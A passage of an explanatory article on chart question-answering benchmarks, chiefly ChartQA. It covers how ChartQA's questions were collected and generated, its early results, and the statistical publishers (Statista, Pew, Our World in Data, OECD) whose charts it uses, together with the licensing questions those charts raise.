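# Chart question-answering benchmarks and the statistical publishers whose charts they use

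## Questions about charts as a test for models

Chart question answering means answering written questions about an image of a chart. Researchers use it to test vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and produce text. A benchmark for this task is a fixed set of chart images and questions with an answer key. A program gives the model each image with its question, compares the reply with the key and reports the share of replies that match. The best-known benchmark, ChartQA, dates from 2022 and uses charts from organisations that publish statistics, such as the Pew Research Center and the OECD.

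The task also has practical uses. Hoque, Kavehzadeh and Masry note in their survey *Chart Question Answering* (2022) that blind people could ask about charts they cannot see. A company could search the charts in its old reports.

### A small chart and four questions

Suppose a newspaper prints a bar chart with the title "Households that own a bicycle, %". It covers three invented towns in two years. These are the values the designer plotted, the chart's underlying data table:

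| Town | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Aldby | 40 | 52 |
| Brant | 35 | 30 |
| Corley | 20 | 44 |

The chart shows each of the six values as a bar. A bar, line, point or slice that represents data is called a mark. A mark's visual attributes stand for parts of the data. Here, a bar's length gives the percentage, its position gives the town and its colour gives the year. A legend in the corner shows that grey is 2010 and orange is 2020. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 60, with a gridline at every ten.

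The designer has also printed the exact figure, called a data label, above each orange bar. The grey bars have no labels, so anyone who wants Brant's figure for 2010 has to notice that the bar ends halfway between the gridlines for 30 and 40.

Here are four questions about the chart:

- What share of households in Corley owned a bicycle in 2020? (44%)
- Was the share in 2010 higher in Aldby or in Brant? (Aldby)
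- By how many percentage points did the share in Corley rise between 2010 and 2020? (24)
- What is the value of the shortest orange bar? (30%)

The question about Corley in 2020 is a lookup, because answering it means reading a single value from the chart. Comparing Aldby with Brant or calculating Corley's rise takes more than one step, and researchers call such questions compositional. The question about the shortest orange bar is also compositional, but it is a visual question too, because it identifies the bar by colour and length without naming a town or a year.

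These categories come from *Answering Questions about Charts and Generating Visual Explanations* (2020), for which Kim, Hoque and Agrawala collected 629 questions that crowdworkers had written about 52 charts, nearly all of them bar charts. About 70% of the questions were compositional, and the most common kind of compositional question asked for a highest or lowest value. Only 12% were visual. The crowdworkers had to write five questions about a chart they had no reason of their own to look at, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what readers with an interest in the chart would ask.

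A "visual" question refers to a chart's visual features, such as colour or length, but its answer may still be printed on the chart. For example, a reader can find the shortest orange bar by picking the smallest of the three orange data labels, without comparing the bars. Kim and colleagues built a question-answering system on a similar idea. It used the chart's specification in code to replace every mention of colour or length with the matching entry in the data table, then passed the reworded question to an existing program for answering questions about tables. The system answered 51% of the 629 questions correctly, against 39% for the table program alone.

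Small details matter more in charts than in photographs. *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) compares a street photograph with a bar chart. Repainting the fire hydrant in the photograph changes only the answers to questions about the hydrant, while swapping two colours in the chart's legend changes the meaning of the whole chart. In the bicycle chart, that swap would turn Corley's rise of 24 points into a fall of 24 points.

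### Real data and real-world charts

The first large datasets used synthetic charts rather than charts made for readers. For *FigureQA*, Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) used a program to generate numbers and draw them as bar, line and pie charts with the Bokeh plotting library. Each bar or line was labelled with the name of its colour. The questions came from 15 templates, such as "Is X the minimum?" and "Does X intersect Y?". Half the answers were yes and half were no, so blind guessing would score about 50%.

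When a program generates the charts, it already has the data and can work out the answer key without human help. To find the smoothest line, for example, the FigureQA code adds up the absolute changes in slope between consecutive segments of each line and picks the line with the lowest total. The FigureQA paper acknowledges that its figures might lack the richness of figures "in the wild".

DVQA followed a few months later. Kafle and colleagues used only bar charts and invented data, but their questions were not limited to yes-or-no answers. Their templates produced questions about a chart's structure ("How many bars are there?"), about single values and about several values at once. The program took labels from the thousand most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts, with odd results. Hoque and colleagues reproduce a DVQA chart with three bars labelled "silver", "month"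 and "reason", and a question about whether "month" sold fewer units than "reason".

DVQA has only 1,576 distinct answers. Short lists like this suited the models of the time, which worked as classifiers. They turned the image and the question into numbers and then picked an answer from a vocabulary fixed during training, as Yi, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey of newer work. A model whose vocabulary lacked the word "Corley" could never give it as an answer. Some later systems avoided this problem by adding the words printed on each new chart to the vocabulary. Current vision-language models generate their replies freely, so they don't have this limit.

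The next two datasets used real numbers instead of invented ones. For *LEAF-QA*, Chaudhry, Shekhar and colleagues (2020) gathered tables from the World Bank, the Indian government, United Nations trade statistics, the US census and stock markets, and redrew them as about 250,000 charts with Matplotlib, another plotting library. Each answer was still a label from the chart, a common word such as "yes" or "none", or a small count. The researchers left out questions that ask for a value because charts present values in too many formats.

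In *PlotQA*, Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) took their data from World Bank Open Data, Open Government Data, the Global Terrorism Database and other online sources. The data covered 841 quantities, including fertility rates, rainfall and coal production, for years between 1960 and 2016. They then used code to draw 224,377 bar, line and dot-line charts with random fonts, colours, gridlines and legend positions.

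To create the questions for PlotQA, Methani and colleagues showed each of 1,400 charts from the dataset to five crowdworkers. They collected 7,000 questions, reduced them to 74 templates and used code to fill in the templates for every chart. Annotators then reworded awkward phrases by hand. The finished dataset has 28.9 million questions, or about 129 per chart.

PlotQA also includes questions whose answers appear neither on the chart nor in a fixed list, such as averages and ratios, which can be almost any number. These make up about four in five of its questions. The best earlier model scored under 8%. PlotQA introduced a system that located the bars, read the printed text, filled in a data table and queried the table. It scored 22.5%. Small errors in early steps carried through to later ones. In one case, the system drew its outline of a bar slightly too tall and read 680 as 760. Human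 annotators scored about 80% on a sample, and most of their mistakes also came from misjudging exact values.

| Dataset | Charts | Question-answer pairs | Numbers | Drawn with | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigureQA | 180,000 | 2.4 million | Invented | Bokeh | Yes or no |
| DVQA | 300,000 | 3.5 million | Invented | Matplotlib | Fixed list |
| LEAF-QA | about 250,000 | 2 million | Real | Matplotlib | Fixed kinds |
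| PlotQA | 224,377 | 28.9 million | Real | Matplotlib | Open |

LEAF-QA and PlotQA therefore contain real data but no real-world charts, meaning charts that a publisher made for human readers. A publisher decides what to plot, in what form and with what explanation, while a program that picks rows and columns at random does not. Hoque and colleagues point to a LEAF-QA line chart with countries along the horizontal axis. The line suggests a gradual change from one country to the next, which is meaningless, and a competent editor would have asked for bars. Some of LEAF-QA's data were not real either, because its code filled gaps in the source tables with random numbers from a normal distribution fitted to the rest of the column.

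### Why researchers wanted publishers' charts

Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion*, described a fairly simple model that beat the human scores on the two oldest datasets, FigureQA and DVQA. They pointed out that the charts in each dataset came from a single plotting library, which limited their variety, and that the questions were formulaic. They did not conclude from the scores that machines could now read charts.

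An earlier experiment had shown signs of the same problem. The DVQA team collected real bar charts from the internet, wrote more than 500 questions about their structure and tested models trained only on DVQA's synthetic charts. The models got about 59% right, compared with around 95% on structure questions about the synthetic charts. The trial was small and used only the easiest type of question, and 59% was still 15 points higher than the score of a model that wasn't given the image. Even so, much of the skill did not carry over to real charts, and the team wrote that training on entirely real charts "would be ideal".

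Chaudhry and colleagues give two reasons why nobody had done this on a large scale. One is copyright, and the other is that a chart copied from a document comes without its underlying numbers. Without those numbers, a program cannot compute the answers, so people have to write them. Kim and colleagues' collection did include published charts and questions written by people, but its 52 charts are too few to train a model on.

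In their 2022 survey, Hoque and colleagues called for large benchmarks with real-world charts and questions written by people. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) made the same case and supplied such a benchmark. Enamul Hoque is an author of the 2020 study, the survey and *ChartQA*, so their agreement is not fully independent. But the complaint about synthetic charts does not come only from Hoque and his co-authors, since the DVQA paper had raised it about its own work.

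### From a score to a claim about reading

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark of publishers' charts, nine in ten of its answers matched the answer key. The claim that the model can read charts is much broader, because it also covers charts and questions outside the benchmark. Inferring this claim from the score requires five premises.

1. The charts resemble those people meet. The resemblance has to extend to style and subject as well as to chart type. A model that copes with plain bars on a white background might fail on a newspaper graphic with arrows, notes and a broken axis.

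2. Nobody could answer the questions without reading the marks. Corley's figure for 2020 stands in print above its bar, and a model could find it by matching words and numbers on the page. Corley's figure for 2010 has no label, so the model has to judge where the grey bar ends.

3. The answer key and the scoring rule are sound. People who write answers make mistakes, and a model that reads the chart correctly then loses the point. The rule must also settle how close an estimate has to be. PlotQA, for instance, accepts any number within 5% of the stored answer.

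4. The model has not learned these charts in training. Developers train models on vast amounts of text and images from the web, which is also where publishers put their charts. A model might recall Corley's 44% from an article about cycling and never use the picture. The random numbers in FigureQA and DVQA, whatever their other faults, did not appear in any article.

5. The questions cover what reading and interpreting a chart involves. The four bicycle questions all have short answers that a program can check. *OpenCQA* (2022), a dataset of questions that call for an explanation, divides its questions into four types: identifying something in a chart, comparing parts of it, summarising its statistical features, such as trends and outliers, and discovering insights that emerge from the chart as a whole. A reader of the bicycle chart might well ask whether cycling is catching on in the region.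 To answer, one has to weigh two rises against a fall, and to notice that the chart gives no hint of how many households each town has.

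## ChartQA and how it was built

ChartQA has two sets of questions about publishers' charts. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608, and a language model generated the other 23,111 from short texts that one publisher, Statista, had put beside its charts. The two sets contain rather different kinds of questions, and the first models tested did about twice as well on the generated set as on the human-written one.

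### Collecting the charts

Masry and colleagues first used a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, to gather bar, line and pie charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD.

The ChartQA team saved the image of each chart from Statista, Our World in Data and the OECD, along with its underlying data table, title, chart type, text description and SVG file. From the fourth publisher, it could save only the images. An SVG file stores a drawing as a list of shapes with coordinates and colours, so a program can read exactly where each bar or label sits. The team turned these positions into bounding boxes, rectangles that mark off each element of the chart, and used the boxes to train software that finds bars and labels in an image.

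The ChartQA team got only images from Pew. To make up for the missing files, they annotated 825 Pew charts by hand, according to *Chart Question Answering with Visual and Logical Reasoning* (Masry, 2022), the master's thesis behind the dataset. The other annotations have flaws too. Masry and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the bounding boxes are "a bit noisy" because some SVG files were corrupt or missing.

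Chaudhry and colleagues had named two obstacles, copyright and missing numbers. The ChartQA team dealt with copyright by choosing publicly available charts from publishers whose terms, as the team read them, allowed academic use. It worked around the missing numbers by paying people to write the questions and answers.

### Questions from crowdworkers

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team required at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% acceptance rate, then tested candidates and kept the best. In each task, a worker answered two questions that someone else had written and then wrote two new ones, with answers. The team expected this to take three to five minutes, which left little time to study the chart, and paid $0.60. At five minutes a task, that comes to $7.20 an hour, five cents below the US minimum wage that the team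 had used as its guide.

The team asked workers for visual questions and for compositional questions with at least two mathematical or logical operations. It made sure workers could see the data labels, so that they could do the arithmetic with printed figures instead of estimates.

A second worker then wrote their own answer to each question. If the two answers matched exactly, as they did for 61% of the questions, that answer went into the key. Otherwise the researchers looked at both and chose the final answer. Workers wrote two questions for each of 4,804 charts, for a total of 9,608 human-written questions.

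To see what they had collected, Masry and colleagues sorted a random sample of 300 human-written questions by type:

| Type | Example (reworded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | In how many years was the poverty rate above 11%? | 43.0% |
| Visual and compositional | Which opinion differs most between the second and third age groups from the left? | 33.3% |
| Data retrieval | How many men, in per cent, consider Valentine's Day overrated? | 13.0% |
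| Visual | What value does the light blue bar furthest to the right have? | 10.7% |

About three-quarters of the questions are compositional, and 44% refer to a visual feature of the chart. Most of the visual references are to colour ("green line") or length ("tallest bar"). Only 8% of the questions with a visual reference mention position.

Masry and colleagues write that the large share of compositional questions reflects what people ask in the real world. The sample can't be evidence of that, because the workers were told to write compositional and visual questions. Kim and colleagues' earlier collection gives some independent evidence that people ask compositional questions, but much less that they ask visual ones, since few of its questions were visual. The mix in ChartQA is better understood as a design choice, meant to supply questions that earlier datasets lacked.

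### One question worked through

The ChartQA paper opens with a Pew line chart about Brazil's economy and a question about which year has the "most divergent opinions". The stored answer is 2015.

The chart has one line for the share of Brazilians who called the economic situation good and another for the share who called it bad. Pew supplied no data table with the image, but Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2015) contain the survey figures. Adding "very good" to "somewhat good", and "very bad" to "somewhat bad", gives these values:

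| Year | Good, % | Bad, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62 | 36 | 26 |
| 2011 | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| 2012 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 2013 | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| 2014 | 32 | 67 | 35 |
| 2015 | 13 | 87 | 74 |

A reader can answer the question from the numbers by subtracting the smaller value from the larger for each of the six years and picking the year with the largest difference. They can also answer it without arithmetic by looking at the lines, which cross between 2013 and 2014 and then spread apart, leaving a gap at the right-hand edge more than twice as wide as anywhere else. Both methods give 2015, so you can't tell from a model's answer which one it used.

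The question's wording is a bit loose, since "divergent" makes sense only if it describes the chart's lines rather than people's opinions. In 2015, 87% of Brazilians agreed that the economy was in a bad state. They disagreed with each other most in 2011, when 54% said it was good and 45% said it was bad.

It also has little to do with what Pew wanted to tell its readers. Zainulbhai (2015), in *Brazil’s corruption scandal, economy drive Rousseff’s ratings to record low*, used the same survey results to show that the share of Brazilians who called the economy good had fallen by 46 points in two years. Answering a question about that fall would have taken one subtraction.

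The paper's second question about the chart asks for the peak value of the orange line, which is 87. To answer it, a model has to pick out the line by colour and find its highest value. The answer does not depend on what the line stands for ("bad") or on the chart's subject (Brazil).

### Questions generated from summaries

Human-written questions are expensive, so Masry and colleagues also generated questions automatically from the short summaries that people had written for Statista's charts. They avoided templates because template-based questions would have sounded too alike.

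The ChartQA team used T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to write questions. They first trained it further on SQuAD, a large collection of questions about passages. One copy learned to pick out phrases in a passage that could serve as answers. Another learned to write a question that a given phrase would answer, using the passage and the phrase.

One summary, for example, lists cancer as the leading cause of death in US state prisons in 2018, with 1,137 deaths, and heart disease as the second, with 1,052. The first model picked out "heart disease" as a possible answer, and the second model turned this into a question about the second leading cause of death. Neither model had the chart or its data table as input.

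Some questions made this way could not be answered from the chart, such as one asking which province includes Cape Town. The team therefore filtered out questions whose answers did not appear in the chart's data table. When they checked 1,250 of the remaining questions by hand, 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct. They then removed the invalid questions from the test set by hand. They describe no such cleaning for the training set, so if the sample is typical, roughly 2,800 of its 20,901 generated questions are flawed.

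The filter also limits which kinds of generated questions are kept. In the bicycle chart, a question about Corley's share in 2020 would pass, because 44 is in the table. So would a question about which town had the higher share in 2010, because "Aldby" is in the table as a label. But a question about how far Corley's share rose would fail, because the answer, 24, has to be calculated. Questions about sums, differences and averages pass only if the result happens to match another entry in the table. The remaining questions are mostly lookups, along with comparisons that the writer of the summary had already made.

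### The size of the dataset

The team randomly divided each set of questions into three parts. Developers train a model on the training questions, use the validation questions to make choices during development, and keep the test questions for the final score.

| Set | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions | 7,398 | 960 | 1,250 | 9,608 |
| Charts with human-written questions | 3,699 | 480 | 625 | 4,804 |
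| Generated questions | 20,901 | 960 | 1,250 | 23,111 |
| Charts with generated questions | 15,474 | 680 | 987 | 17,141 |

Human-written questions make up 29% of the whole dataset but half of the test set. The test set still has this split in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, which lists 2,500 test questions in two groups of 1,250.

Masry and colleagues give a total of 20,882 charts, but the counts in the table add up to 21,945, which is 1,063 more. The table probably counts some charts twice because they have both human-written and generated questions. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) offers some support for this, as it lists 18,317 ChartQA images in its training data, while the training column above adds up to 19,173 charts.

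The other mismatch is in the bar chart percentages, which add up to 109%. The ChartQA paper calls a chart simple if its data table has two columns and complex if it has more, and it reports that 79.4% of the bar charts are simple and 29.6% are complex. A single wrong digit could explain this, since either 70.4% and 29.6% or 79.4% and 20.6% would add up to 100%. Masry repeats both the chart total and the bar percentages uncorrected in the thesis. Neither error affects benchmark scores, but the number of complex bar charts remains uncertain.

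### The first results

The experiments in the 2022 paper predate today's general-purpose vision-language models, so their scores don't measure what AI can do now. The experiments still show which parts of the task were difficult, because the team could switch parts on and off.

Most of the ChartQA paper's systems worked in two stages. Software first converted the chart image into a data table, and a model then used the table to answer the question. To build the table, the software located the corners of the bars or the points on the lines, estimated the scale from the axis numbers and matched each value to a nearby label or a legend colour.

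For the second stage, the team compared four models. T5 received the question and the table as text and wrote an answer. TaPas, a model made for tables, selected cells and chose an operation to apply to them, such as a sum or a count. VL-T5 and VisionTaPas were versions of T5 and TaPas that also received information from the image. Masry and colleagues built VisionTaPas themselves and added differences and ratios to its operations. It could not chain calculations, so it could not do the six subtractions and the comparison in the Brazil question.

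Each model ran twice, once with the true data table and once with the table the software had extracted. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and a number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the stored answer. The last two columns show the score with the extracted table separately for each half of the test set.

| Model | Image used by the answering model | True table | Extracted table | Human-written half | Generated half |
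|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | No | 51.80 | 41.28 | 28.72 | 53.84 |
| T5 | No | 59.80 | 41.04 | 25.12 | 56.96 |
| VL-T5 | Yes | 59.12 | 41.56 | 26.24 | 56.88 |
| VisionTaPas | Yes | 61.84 | 45.52 | 29.60 | 61.44 |

The team also tested the model by Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues that had beaten the human scores on FigureQA and DVQA. It scored 4.8% on ChartQA. The model was a classifier that picked each answer from a fixed list, and most ChartQA answers are not on any such list.

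#### With and without the true table

VisionTaPas scored 61.84% with the true table and 45.52% with the extracted one. The questions and images were the same both times, so the 16-point difference came from errors in extracting the numbers from the chart. Even with the true table, the model got 38% of the questions wrong because it failed to understand the question, link it to the right marks or do the calculation.

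A comparison with DVQA's synthetic bar charts suggests that these later steps were the larger problem. With extracted tables, VisionTaPas scored 49 points higher on DVQA than on ChartQA. With the true tables, it scored 99% on DVQA, and the gap was still 38 points. Supplying the true tables closed less than a quarter of the gap, but it should have closed most of it if ChartQA was hard mainly because real-world charts are difficult to convert into tables.

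The image helped little once a model had the right numbers. T5, which used only the table, scored 59.80%, two points behind VisionTaPas and slightly ahead of VL-T5. The questions may still have had visual content. Masry and colleagues suspect that many of them refer to several chart elements at once, and that VL-T5 could not keep track of these references.

#### Human-written and generated questions

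With the extracted tables, VisionTaPas answered 61.44% of the generated questions correctly but only 29.60% of the human-written ones. One explanation is that the generated questions are mostly lookups, and two other results in the paper support this.

The researchers sorted 200 human-written test questions by type. VisionTaPas answered 60% of the retrieval questions correctly, almost the same as its score on the generated half of the test set. It got 35% of the compositional questions right and 16% of the purely visual ones (6 of 37). The groups were small, but the type of question seems to have affected the model's accuracy more than whether a person had written it.

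In the other, they removed the model's ability to calculate differences and ratios. Its score on the human-written half fell by almost five points. On the generated half it rose slightly, from 61.44% to 61.60%, as one would expect if almost none of those questions require subtraction.

The two halves are equal in size, so the overall score of 45.52 is the average of 29.60 and 61.44 and does not show the gap between them. A model with 45% on both halves would have about the same overall score, though it would be much better at compositional questions and worse at lookups.

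A model with a higher average can still do worse on the harder, human-written questions. Masry and colleagues also trained a version of VL-T5 on PlotQA's synthetic charts before training it on ChartQA, which raised its score on the human-written half from 26.24% to 40.08%. It scored 63.60% on the generated half and 51.84% overall. *SIMPLOT* (2024), a paper about a later chart question-answering method, reports that MatCha, a chart model from 2022, scored 64.2% overall, 12 points more than this version of VL-T5. MatCha's lead came entirely from the generated half, where it scored 90.2%. On the human-written half it scored 38.2%, slightly less than VL-T5.

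Some researchers still report the halves separately for this reason. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) labels the human-written questions "complex" and the generated ones "trivial". One model in the study scored 4.3 points higher with a new training method than with standard training on a sample of the human-written questions, and 0.2 points higher on a sample of the generated ones. A single average would have shown a gain of about two points.

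## The statistical publishers behind the charts

All of ChartQA's generated questions and about half of its human-written ones are about charts from Statista. The charts for the remaining questions come from the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. These four organisations get their numbers in different ways and write for different readers, so their charts differ. The most important difference for a benchmark is whether a publisher prints the values on the marks or leaves readers to estimate them from an axis.

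### Statista

Statista is a German company that started in 2007 and sells access to statistics. In a press release, Statista (2025) says its database has more than 1.5 million statistics on over 80,000 topics, and lists businesses, governments, and research and educational institutions as its users. Some of its charts are free to view, and the rest require a paid account, which many universities buy for their students and staff.

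About half of Statista's numbers come from its own surveys and market models. Statista's *Trustworthy data from reliable resources*, a web page from about 2020, attributes 49% of the company's statistics to its own work, 35% to partnerships with market research institutes and industry data suppliers, and 16% to public sources. It counts about 22,500 sources. Statista's *Campus License* (2024), a product description for universities, gives the same number of sources and mentions statistical offices, ministries, international organisations and trade journals. A library guide from Copenhagen Business School names the World Bank, the US Census Bureau and the International Monetary Fund as examples, and adds that Statista usually gets figures from closed sources through press releases.

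Many Statista charts therefore use numbers that someone else collected, though Statista's editors chose what to plot and how. This gives ChartQA a wide range of subjects but also means that the data from its four publishers overlap. The same World Bank population figure can appear on Statista and on Our World in Data in two different designs. The 49% figure may not hold for ChartQA, because it describes Statista's whole catalogue and the ChartQA team collected only charts that were open to the public.

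A typical Statista chart has blue bars on a white background, pale gridlines and the exact value printed above or beside each bar. Bars for a second or third series are usually dark navy or grey. Line charts often have a label at every point, unless there are too many points to fit them. The layout hardly changes from one subject to the next, so a chart of beer sales looks much like a chart of prison deaths. This uniformity makes Statista's charts resemble the synthetic datasets, each drawn with a single plotting library, although an editor has chosen a sensible chart for Statista's data.

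### Pew Research Center

The Pew Research Center is a non-profit organisation in Washington that studies public opinion and social trends. It publishes free reports, mainly for the general public, including the journalists who report its findings. Pew collects most of its own data through surveys. Many of its US results come from the American Trends Panel, a group of adults who regularly answer its questionnaires. It also runs surveys abroad, such as the one used for the Brazil chart in the ChartQA paper.

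Pew's reports project respondents' answers onto a whole population, as Information Today notes in a roundup of Pew's work. A bar labelled 55% is therefore an estimate, and a second survey on the same day might have found 53% or 57%. The margin of error usually appears in the report's methodology rather than on the chart. ChartQA's answer key gives the printed figure as exact, which is reasonable for a test of reading, but interpreting the poll requires taking the margin of error into account.

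Pew's designers make charts for particular reports, so the layouts vary more than Statista's. The title often states the finding, and a line in italics below it explains what the percentages measure. Many of the charts are rows of horizontal bars, divided into segments for answers such as "approve" and "disapprove", with the figure printed inside each segment. Because the figures are there, the designers often leave out the value axis, so readers have to use the printed numbers. On line charts, Pew often labels only some of the points, such as the first and last.

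*Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pie chart from ChartQA that is probably one of Pew's. In it, 55% of Americans said the US did not have a responsibility to do something about the violence in Iraq, 39% said it did and 6% didn't know. The question is whether the two smallest slices add up to more than the largest one. As with the Brazil question, a model can answer by doing the sum or by seeing that the largest slice fills more than half of the circle.

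### Our World in Data and the OECD

Our World in Data is a free website about global problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. A non-profit organisation and researchers at the University of Oxford run it. Most of the data comes from United Nations agencies, the World Bank, other official bodies and academic studies. A note under each chart names the source. The site is meant for general readers as well as researchers and teachers.

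Its charts are interactive, and readers can choose which countries to show. In line charts, each country's name appears at the right-hand end of its line, so there is often no separate legend. Values usually appear only when the reader points at a year. Bar charts that rank countries, however, have a value printed at the end of each bar.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly high-income countries. Its members' governments and statistical offices send it data on subjects such as employment, taxes and schools. OECD statisticians fit the figures to common definitions, because countries may, for example, count unemployed people differently. The main readers are policymakers comparing their own country with others, so many OECD charts have one bar or line for each member country, with one country or the OECD average in a stronger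 colour. As on Our World in Data, the exact values often appear only when the reader points at a mark.

Someone on the OECD website can get an exact figure by moving the mouse over a chart, but a model that receives a saved image of the chart has to estimate the figure from the axis, unless the values were displayed when the image was saved. Some of ChartQA's images may have more printed values than is usual on these two sites, because the team wanted its crowdworkers to have data labels for their arithmetic.

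### How much each publisher counts

Masry and colleagues list the charts by publisher and type. The table below combines their two Statista groups, one with human-written questions and one with generated questions. Its last three columns are calculated from their counts.

| Publisher | Bar | Line | Pie | Total | Share of all charts | Share of charts with human-written questions | Expected share of test questions |
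|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statista | 16,919 | 2,169 | 537 | 19,625 | 89% | 52% | 76% |
| Pew | 783 | 249 | 271 | 1,303 | 6% | 27% | 14% |
| Our World in Data | 507 | 279 | 0 | 786 | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| OECD | 128 | 103 | 0 | 231 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| All | 18,337 | 2,800 | 808 | 21,945 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 76% in the last column is an estimate of the share of test questions that are about Statista charts. All 1,250 generated questions in the test set are about Statista charts. The other 1,250 are human-written, with two questions per chart, and 52% of the charts with human-written questions come from Statista. If the random split kept that proportion, about 646 of the human-written test questions are about Statista charts, which brings the total to 1,896 of 2,500. Because the split was random, the actual share could differ by a percentage point or two.

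The total of 21,945 probably counts 1,063 charts twice. These would all be from Statista, the only publisher whose charts can have both kinds of questions, but Statista's share is still 89% if they are counted once. Similarly, the two halves of the test set list 1,612 charts in total, but Islam and colleagues count 1,509 images.

These weights limit what we can learn from the overall score. A model that failed every question about OECD charts could still score about 98%, and one that could read only Statista charts could score 76%. Reporting a separate score for each publisher would help, but the OECD score would be imprecise. The test set probably has about 60 questions on OECD charts, so the margin of error for a model that gets 80% of them right is roughly ten points either way.

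The publishers also differ in the types of chart they supply. Lines account for 45% of the OECD charts and 35% of those from Our World in Data, but only 11% of Statista's. ChartQA has few charts from the OECD and Our World in Data, which most often leave values off their lines, and many from Statista, which usually prints a number on every bar. Across all the charts, 84% are bars, 13% are lines and just under 4% are pies. The mix is more even among the charts with human-written questions, with 65% bars, 21% lines and 14% pies. ChartQA has no maps, although Our World in Data publishes many.

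### Topics, countries and language

Politics is a common subject in the charts from all four publishers, according to Masry and colleagues, followed by the economy, health and society. Pew's charts are the most concentrated, with 45.4% of them, or about 590, covering US politics and policy. If these charts have a proportional share of the test set, around 150 of its questions are about US politics, two and a half times as many as there are about OECD charts on any subject.

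The choice of publishers also favours some countries. Pew's charts are mainly about the United States, and the OECD's about its members. Statista covers more than 150 countries, but it sells market data, so it probably has more charts about large consumer markets than about small, poor countries. Of the four, Our World in Data covers the world most evenly, and it accounts for about 8% of the test questions.

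The country a chart covers matters more for matching the question to the chart's labels than for reading the marks, since bars are read the same way whatever country they represent. For example, a question about "Republicans" may refer to a bar labelled "Rep/Lean Rep", Pew's usual abbreviation for supporters of the Republican Party and people who lean towards it. A model trained on a lot of American news can probably make that link, but it may have learned much less about the parties in a Kenyan or Indonesian chart.

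Statista publishes in English, German, Spanish and French, but ChartQA's questions and charts are in English. A high score is no evidence that a model can read a chart in Arabic or Hindi. Even languages that use the same digits can format numbers differently. A German publisher would write 1,137 deaths in US state prisons as 1.137, which an English reader could take for slightly more than one.

### Other datasets that use the same publishers

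Several other datasets draw on the same websites, including Chart-to-Text, which tests whether a model can summarize a chart. Its test set has 5,222 charts from Statista and 1,393 from Pew, so Statista's share is 79%, close to its share of the ChartQA test questions. The similarity is unsurprising because Masry, Joty and Hoque worked on both datasets.

VisText, a dataset of charts with captions, then took the data tables from the Statista part of Chart-to-Text and redrew them as 12,441 new charts. These have Statista's subjects and numbers but not its design, so they are not real-world charts in the sense used here. OpenCQA, whose questions call for an explanation, takes its charts from Pew. The 1,159 charts in its test set include area charts and scatter plots as well as bar, line and pie charts.

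*MultiChartQA* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) contains questions that require several charts at once. It uses 500 sets of related charts from ten websites. The OECD and Our World in Data supplied 58 sets each and Pew supplied 56, which together make up 34% of the total. The largest group, with 129 sets, came from research papers. Statista isn't among the ten sources, so familiarity with Statista's layout gives a model no advantage on this benchmark.

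*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can estimate values that are not printed on a chart. Most of its 2,453 questions are about synthetic charts, but 352 are about real ones from sites "such as Statista and Our World in Data". People picked out charts with good image quality and no printed values, so at least some charts on these sites have no data labels. Because the researchers selected for unlabelled charts, the sample doesn't show how common they are.

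A model that does well on both ChartQA and Chart-to-Text can answer questions about charts and summarize them. But because the two benchmarks use mostly the same kind of chart, the second result adds little evidence that the model can handle charts from other publishers. A good score on MultiChartQA would add more, because two-thirds of its chart sets come from elsewhere.

### Permission to use the charts

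Masry and colleagues explain in an ethics statement why they thought they could use the charts. As they read the terms in 2022, Statista gave people access to its public charts for academic purposes, and Pew let people download and publish its content if they credited Pew. The OECD allowed users to crawl its data and use it for any purpose unless a restriction applied. Our World in Data made all its data open access.

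The team collected Statista's charts with a crawler, but Statista's *Terms and Conditions (TC)* (2020) ban any use of the service by "mechanical, robotic, scripted or any other automated means", even by visitors without an account. The same clause is in Statista's *Terms and Conditions (TC)* (2016). The company can make exceptions by written agreement, but the ethics statement mentions no such agreement. The statement covers only permission to use the charts in academic work, not permission to download 19,000 of them with a program.

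This doesn't settle whether the team broke any law. Some countries let researchers copy works for computational analysis even if a contract forbids it. Singapore, where three of the five authors worked or studied, is one of them. The conditions vary by country, and the answer may depend on where the copying took place.

Statista has since added a sentence to the clause on automated use in its *Terms and Conditions* (2024). It prohibits automated reading or extraction of the data, "including its use for the purpose of training artificial intelligence". The terms already banned crawling, so the addition mainly makes clear that the ban applies to AI developers.

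Some university libraries warn their users about a further restriction. Tri-College Libraries' *Statista*, a guide for students at three US colleges, tells them not to use Statista content with any third-party generative AI tool. Wofford College gives a similar rule but exempts some enterprise and API licences, which let an organisation use a model under agreed conditions. Read literally, the rule covers running a chart benchmark as well as training a model, because a researcher who downloads a chart through the library and sends it to a commercial model with a question is using Statista content with a third-party tool.

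Statista's terms bar crawlers from its data, but the company has begun selling access to AI companies and their customers. In November 2025 it launched a service that lets assistants such as Claude and Gemini look up more than a million of its statistics. An assistant using the service can retrieve a figure directly instead of reading it off a chart.

Other websites have moved in the same direction. As Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2025), in *Web scraping for research*, observe, platforms have greatly restricted access to their data as AI has made large collections of text more valuable. But the trend does not extend to all four publishers:

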